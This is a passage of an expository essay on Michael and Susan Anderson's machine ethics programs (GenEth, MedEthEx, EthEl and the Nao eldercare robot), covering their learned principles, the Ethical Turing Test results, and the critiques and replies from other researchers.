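| Case 2 reversed: (0, −2, 2) | Not covered | Not covered |

The program also checks for contradictions. In Case 3 the driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital, and the car should leave him alone. In Case 5 he is driving far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and the car should take over. Suppose GenEth recorded only autonomy and speed, each from −1 to 1. Leaving the driver alone would have the same differentials in both cases, 2 for autonomy and −2 for speed, but it would be right in one and wrong in the other.

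If both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in a way the program has not recorded. The ethicist can add a feature, such as the harm to a passenger who arrives too late, or widen the scale so that reckless speeding scores −2. Both changes appear in the published cases. Such changes make disagreements easier to locate, but they also let ethicists defend a bad verdict, since some difference between two cases can nearly always be found. Ethicists still have to judge whether the difference matters morally.

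### A conflict outside the training cases

From all six cases GenEth produced a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if any of these holds for the differentials:

- lane ≥ 1;
- collision ≥ 1;
- harm prevention ≥ 1;
- speed limit ≥ 1 and harm prevention ≥ −1;
- lane, autonomy, speed limit and harm prevention all ≥ −1.

The principle gives the right answer in all six training cases, but a calculation that is not in the paper shows that it can give contradictory answers in others. Suppose a car can stay in its lane and hit a pedestrian, or swerve into an empty lane and miss her. Staying rather than swerving has differentials of (0, 2, 0, 0, −4), which satisfy the lane clause, so staying is preferable. Swerving rather than staying has differentials of (0, −2, 0, 0, 4), which satisfy the harm clause, so swerving is preferable. The same contradiction arises if the driver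 swerves and the car would pull him back, which changes only the autonomy differential.

Anderson and Anderson (2015) write in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that a principle of this kind can define a transitive ordering of actions, with equally good actions grouped together. A program could treat the pedestrian case as a tie, as it would two identical actions, but it might then choose to hit the pedestrian. A principle that fits the training cases may not rank the actions in new cases sensibly.

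The fault comes from how the program generalizes. The lane clause places no limit on harm because none of the six cases required one, and Anderson and colleagues had accepted in 2006 that such clauses are speculative until a counterexample is found. An ethicist could add the pedestrian as a seventh case. But if GenEth then raised the harm bound in the lane clause by the minimum needed, to −3, the same conflict would remain for a harm differential of −2. MedEthEx did not have this problem because the team could check all 18 combinations. For larger domains, a program could list every pair in which both actions come out preferable and ask ethicists about those.

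### Justifying a choice

If the car takes control from a drifting driver, it can justify this by citing the lane clause and then Case 2, which produced that clause. Anderson and Anderson regard the case as a second justification, by analogy. They chose ILP partly because it makes such justifications possible and partly because it can learn from few examples. In the 2014 paper they reject support vector machines, a statistical method for classifying data, because the resulting models have almost no explanatory power.

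Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, agree that GenEth can explain its decisions by reporting how two options compare on each feature and citing the relevant part of the principle. They also observe that the ethical reasoning systems they survey mostly get their information from very simple mechanisms or from people who supply it in a convenient form. GenEth can generate explanations only once the features have scores, so a car that mistook a pedestrian for a bale of hay could produce a perfectly logical explanation of the wrong decision. Anderson and Anderson leave it to other parts of the machine to estimate the features and how likely they are.

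### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test adapts Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by comparing its answers with a person's. Ethicists and the machine face the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its choices match theirs. The 2014 test had 28 multiple-choice questions in four domains: reminding patients to take medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. About 60 percent of the questions were training cases.

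The five ethicists who took part agreed with the system on 123 of 140 answers, or 88 percent. One of them, the project's own ethicist, agreed every time. Without that person, the figure is 95 of 112, or 85 percent. The other four disagreed with the system on three, three, four and seven questions, but a majority of the five agreed with it on every question.

The training questions show whether other ethicists share the verdicts that the program learned, but they cannot show that it generalizes. Only 11 questions were new, so the outside ethicists gave 44 answers on unfamiliar cases. Those answers are enough to make the method look promising in simple dilemmas, but far too few to estimate how often a deployed machine would go wrong.

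The most disputed domain was treatment refusal, the dilemma the team had started with because it expected agreement there. Anderson and Anderson reply that people are less likely to want an autonomous machine in such a sensitive area. They also suggest that rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features would improve the results. It probably would, but it would also steer the ethicists toward the features the program already uses, and the choice of those features is part of what needs testing.

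### The objection to intuition

*GenEth* (2018), a longer journal article on the program, still holds that a consensus of ethicists should determine a machine's principles. At a conference on AI, ethics and society the same year, Hooker and Kim argued that machine ethics should not rest on intuition at all. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments have found that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions. They doubt that ethicists' intuitions are better, though they admit that the review they cite is about whether ethicists live up to their beliefs, not about the intuitions themselves. They also think it odd to build driverless cars because people make mistakes and then train the cars on human intuition.

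Hooker and Kim also object to how the Andersons score violations of autonomy. Suppose a company could please ten thousand shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim argue that the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to outweigh the benefits, although −2 would be enough if there were only one shareholder. This would be a serious problem for a weighted sum, but the Andersons had given up weighted sums for much the same reason. In MedEthEx, no amount of benefit can justify challenging a fully autonomous refusal, because every clause that would permit it requires an autonomy differential of at least −2. A similar bound could protect the manager however many shareholders there were.

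Hooker and Kim start from the idea that every action has reasons and so takes the form "if these conditions hold, do this." Their main test is whether the agent can rationally believe that the reasons would still apply if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. A thief who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails, because the shop would lock up its watches if everyone did this. An action also must not interfere with other people's plans without their informed consent. Among the actions that pass both tests, the agent should choose the one expected to do the most good.

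The best reply in the Andersons' work is that their method does more than accept intuitions. It records each verdict, exposes contradictions, and shows whether ethicists disagree about the features of a case, their degree or their relative weight. Hooker and Kim's method also needs judgment. An ambulance driver who uses his siren to reach a meeting on time might pass their main test if his reason were narrow enough, because few drivers would share it. They answer that his real reason must be broader, since he would do the same for other appointments, but a person has to work that out before applying the logic.

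The two approaches also differ on a patient who skips a pill that would have made her slightly more comfortable. The Andersons would not have a machine tell her supervisor, because they think this would violate her autonomy for a small benefit. Hooker and Kim see no violation unless telling the supervisor interferes with something she plans to do, and a preference that nobody knows does not count as a plan. This narrow idea of autonomy gives her no say over who hears about her medical decisions.

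## Eldercare robots, critics and present AI models, 2008–2026

MedEthEx only gave advice, but the Andersons' next program, EthEl (short for "ethical eldercare"), chose its own actions using the principle MedEthEx had learned. Anderson and Anderson (2008) presented it in *ETHEL* at a symposium on AI in eldercare. EthEl reminds a patient to take medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer, usually a doctor. It weighs the same three duties as MedEthEx (nonmaleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy) and treats notifying the overseer like trying again to change a patient's mind.

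For each medicine, the doctor enters five things:

- the time to take it;
- the most harm that could come from not taking it (none, some or considerable);
- the number of hours before that harm would occur;
- the most good the medicine is likely to do;
- the number of hours before the patient would lose that benefit.

The program uses these to calculate how fast its scores should change. As the hours pass without a dose, reminding the patient scores higher on preventing harm and doing good, and not reminding him scores lower. Once he ignores a reminder, the scores for notifying rise and those for not notifying fall in the same way. EthEl acts when the principle favors acting over waiting.

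In an invented example, suppose the harm or loss of benefit builds up steadily over four hours, and notifying always has an autonomy differential of −2. MedEthEx's clauses then give these results:

| What is at stake | When notifying becomes preferable |
|---|---|
| Considerable harm | After 1 hour |
| Some harm | After 2 hours |
| Considerable benefit, no harm | After 3 hours |
| Some benefit, no harm | Never |

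In the top row, the harm score has risen to 0.5 out of a possible 2 after one hour. The nonmaleficence score is +0.5 for notifying and −0.5 for not notifying, a differential of 1, which is the lowest that justifies challenging this patient.

In a 2015 scenario, Anderson and Anderson imagine EthEl dealing with a missed dose. A resident who is busy talking says he will take his medicine later. For now the medicine would only make him more comfortable, so EthEl accepts the delay and continues its rounds. It later reminds him again because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain without the medicine, but he ignores the reminder. Accepting another delay would now violate nonmaleficence, so EthEl explains this to him and tells a nurse when he still does not agree.

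None of EthEl's five inputs concerns a patient's reasons for refusing. MedEthEx would accept a fully autonomous refusal however much harm it did, but EthEl's principle has no such exception. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson (2010) assume that the patient is a competent adult and state that the robot should challenge him whenever doing otherwise would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote his welfare. A robot following this rule could therefore report the religious patient from MedEthEx's training cases, whose refusal a doctor should accept.

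### The Nao demonstration

In 2010 the Andersons programmed the principle into Nao, a toddler-sized humanoid robot from the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find a patient, walk over with the medicine, talk in ordinary language and email the overseer. In their *Scientific American* article "Robot Be Good", they wrote that to their knowledge Nao was the first robot to rely on an ethical principle. The learning had taken place while they were designing the software, so Nao applied a fixed principle.

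The article opens with a scene in which two residents of an assisted-living facility want the TV remote at the same time, and a robot gives it to the one who did not get to watch her favorite show the day before. The Andersons say this scene is theoretical. Fairness was not among the three duties in their demonstration, and Nao could choose only among a few options for reminding the patient or accepting his decision.

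Still, the demonstration showed that a principle learned from cases about doctors could control a physical robot. It could not show how patients would react to such a robot over weeks of missed doses, and it did not solve the problem of detecting what a patient needs. AZoRobotics reports that another Nao project, involving students, worked on recognizing sounds such as a patient crying out for help.

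### Ranking every action

The Andersons call their general design case-supported principle-based behavior. Whenever the robot has to choose its next action, it scores every ethically significant action on every duty, uses the principle to rank them and carries out the top one. If several tie for first place, it may pick any of them.

This differs from using ethics only to veto actions. A robot that merely avoided forbidden actions could stay in its charging corner all day, but EthEl leaves once its battery is full because helping residents then ranks higher. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Susan Anderson added that the robot never has to work out whether a situation is an ethical one, since it uses the principle to choose even its most trivial actions.

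With Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, the Andersons built a fuller version for Nao. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list ten perceptions, such as a low battery or a refused medication, along with seven duties and six actions. In their worked example, three of the duties score 0 for every action: minimizing harm, avoiding long periods without interaction, and preventing immobility. The other four have these scores:

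| Action | Honor commitments | Stay ready | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind the patient | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage with the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn the patient | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle selects reminding the patient. Adding up the scores would not settle the choice, because charging, reminding and seeking a task all total −1. Sorting the actions by the principle works only if its comparisons are consistent. If the principle contradicts itself, as GenEth's driving principle can, the winning action may depend on the order in which the program lists the actions.

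*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes a simulated robot and a real one that work this way. The Ethical Turing Test had covered medication reminders, but only as written questions. Those results are little evidence of how a robot will perform when it must also perceive what is happening, assign the scores and keep choosing well all day.

*Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to the critics from eight researchers, including both Andersons. The Andersons say they have observed ethical behavior in unanticipated situations in their own projects. Another contributor, the roboticist Alan Winfield, writes that the only explicit ethical agents in existence are a handful of laboratory prototypes. Researchers could run a trial in a care home, counting missed doses and needless calls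 to nurses and asking residents whether they felt respected.

### Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's critique

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins of the Technical University of Delft examine the reasons machine ethicists give for their work and find none of them good enough. They propose a moratorium on commercializing robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, which would leave academics free to study such robots.

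They argue that if the goal is to keep machines from hurting people, the right word is "safe", not "moral". Lawn mowers have guards and elevator doors have sensors, and nobody thinks either needs to reason about ethics. Even a machine in a life-and-death setting need not have a moral role. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its information to a human operator, who makes the decision.

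The Andersons reply that ethics is about finding the best action, and sometimes the best action does some harm. A robot minding a small child might have to push him down to stop him from running in front of a car. Fabio Fossa, another of the eight, imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, but whose robot caregiver keeps feeding her without causing injury. The robot is physically safe, but it overrides a decision that is hers to make.

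Both examples show that safety in the narrow sense is not enough, but not that the robot itself has to reason from moral principles. Alejandro Rosas, also one of the eight, points out that designers can build suitable responses into a healthcare robot with a limited job. EthEl illustrates his point, because a simple timer would do the same thing for any one medicine in the table of waiting times. An explicit principle becomes more useful in the later version, where seven duties can conflict in more ways than a designer could easily list.

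An explicit principle can also be a security risk, because being able to find and read it helps attackers as well as auditors. Winfield reports that he and a colleague turned an ethical robot into a competitive or aggressive one by changing less than one line of code.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object that calling a robot "moral" invites people to believe it cares about them. They add that some philosophers consider emotions necessary for moral judgment, in which case a moral machine would need emotions that nobody knows how to build. The Andersons agree that it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them, though they call EthEl "she", which could encourage that belief. But they repeat Susan Anderson's earlier point that emotions can carry people away, and they ask only that a machine recognize the feelings of others and respond properly.

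Emotions sometimes lead people astray, but this does not prove that judgment works well without them. The Andersons' method offers a better answer because its verdicts come from human ethicists. If a person must feel compassion to see that a patient's pain matters, the ethicists can supply that insight when they judge the training cases. But a machine without feelings may be unable to notice when a new case has a relevant feature that nobody thought to record.

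### Whether ethical machines would improve people

Susan Anderson believes that interacting with ethical robots could inspire people to behave more ethically, according to UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot*. In their reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, the Andersons argue that evolution has led people to favor themselves and their own group, but that designers can leave this bias out of a machine, which could then be a good role model.

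Van Wynsberghe and Robbins fear the opposite. Following Aristotle, they hold that people gain moral understanding through practice and that this practice is part of a good life. If people hand their moral decisions to machines, they may lose the skill. The Andersons answer that faster progress would be better than letting people go on doing terrible things to one another while they slowly learn. Adam Poulsen, the responses' lead author, compares the worry about lost skill to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and says nobody has shown that Socrates was right.

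Neither side offers evidence about people who live with such machines. The effect probably depends largely on how people use them. A nurse who reads EthEl's reasons and sometimes disagrees is still practicing moral judgment, while one who waits for its emails may not be. A robot can also teach only so much by example, because people admire someone who keeps a promise when it is hard to do so, and a robot that never wanted to break a promise has not resisted any temptation.

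The Andersons' stronger claim is that building ethical machines can improve ethics as a subject. They expect the work to uncover principles implicit in ethicists' judgments, expose inconsistencies and direct attention to everyday dilemmas instead of extreme hypothetical ones. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that ethical theories have little to do with how people really reason, so programming them into machines will not explain human morality. This objection misses the Andersons' main point, which is about how people *should* reason.

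The Andersons also think that asking how machines should treat us offers a new way to approach ethics. When people discuss how to treat one another, they may be trying to protect or improve their own positions. Asking how machines should treat us removes part of that motive, because none of us is the machine. The Andersons compare this to Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles of justice without knowing what place in society they will have. They had already argued in 2015 that people would agree more easily on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat one another.

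The comparison is only partly right, because Rawls's veil hides everyone's position, whereas a resident who wants privacy and a daughter who wants to hear about every missed pill both know their own. The question does remove the temptation to excuse one's own conduct, which is still useful. But the answers may not apply to people. We can ask a robot to serve us whenever it has enough battery power, while a human caregiver has a life of her own and may sometimes say no.

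Susan Anderson's view of the dangers of AI follows from the same hopes. In 2021 she said that AI is neutral in itself and that whether to fear it depends on how people develop it and who uses it. In her view, machines modeled on human self-centeredness could become "super weapons" if anyone could use them. In the Inquirer opinion piece *The promise of ethical machines*, she writes that ethical machines would pose no threat and would show us how to behave "if we are to survive as a species."

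Almost by definition, an ethical machine would not threaten humanity. In practice, safety depends on whether developers can tell that they have built such a machine, and whether it stays ethical when someone tampers with it. Winfield's altered robot shows that designing a machine well does not control who uses it.

### Influence and resemblance

The Andersons have most clearly influenced other work in machine ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues analyze the Andersons' programs in their survey, as do Dennis and Fisher in theirs, and Hooker and Kim developed their Kantian alternative partly by reworking the Andersons' medication dilemmas. In his part of the 2019 responses, Ben Byford cites the Andersons' 2017 work as an example of techniques that can make a robot's capabilities and rules easier to inspect.

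Poulsen's own care robots put safety first and then adapt to each user's values. In a study with 102 participants, he found such a robot acceptable and usable. This is a real alternative to the Andersons' method because the patient, rather than a panel of ethicists, decides how much privacy or company matters. It would suit many everyday choices in eldercare, where sensible people may want different things.

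At least one other proposal resembles the Andersons' work, though nothing shows that they influenced it. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* describes a model that judges a situation by the agent's character, the action and its consequences, then uses deontic logic to work out what is obligatory or forbidden. Like the Andersons' robots, the model combines several moral considerations explicitly, but many ethicists had done that on paper before the Andersons.

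### Michael Anderson's doubt about deep learning

Current language models test one of Michael Anderson's predictions. In the 2021 interview he said that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, did not seem to have much to offer machine ethics, because it needs a great deal of data and he thought there was very little data about ethics. He also called such systems black boxes and doubted that anyone could guarantee their ethical behavior.

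His worry about data has not held up well. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it about how people treat one another, and developers can write more for the purpose. But more text does not resolve his other complaint, that nobody has vetted the data, because people write down their excuses as readily as their good advice. Developers can correct for this in later training, but somebody then has to decide which answers are better. Michael Anderson had said in the interview that people would have to do the hard work of determining how they want such systems to behave toward them.

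The doubt about guarantees is harder to answer. Byford, writing in Poulsen and colleagues, also argues that if designers build an ethical machine with machine learning, it may be impossible to examine the machine's intentions, however good the designers' own were.

The Andersons' programs are still easier to check than language models. When EthEl notifies a nurse, anyone can see which clause led to that choice, whereas a language model's explanation of its answer may not describe what produced it. As with GenEth, though, something has to supply the scores, for instance by recognizing that a resident is confused. Deep learning is well suited to that, so a capable eldercare robot would probably need it even if the robot used an explicit principle to make the final choice.
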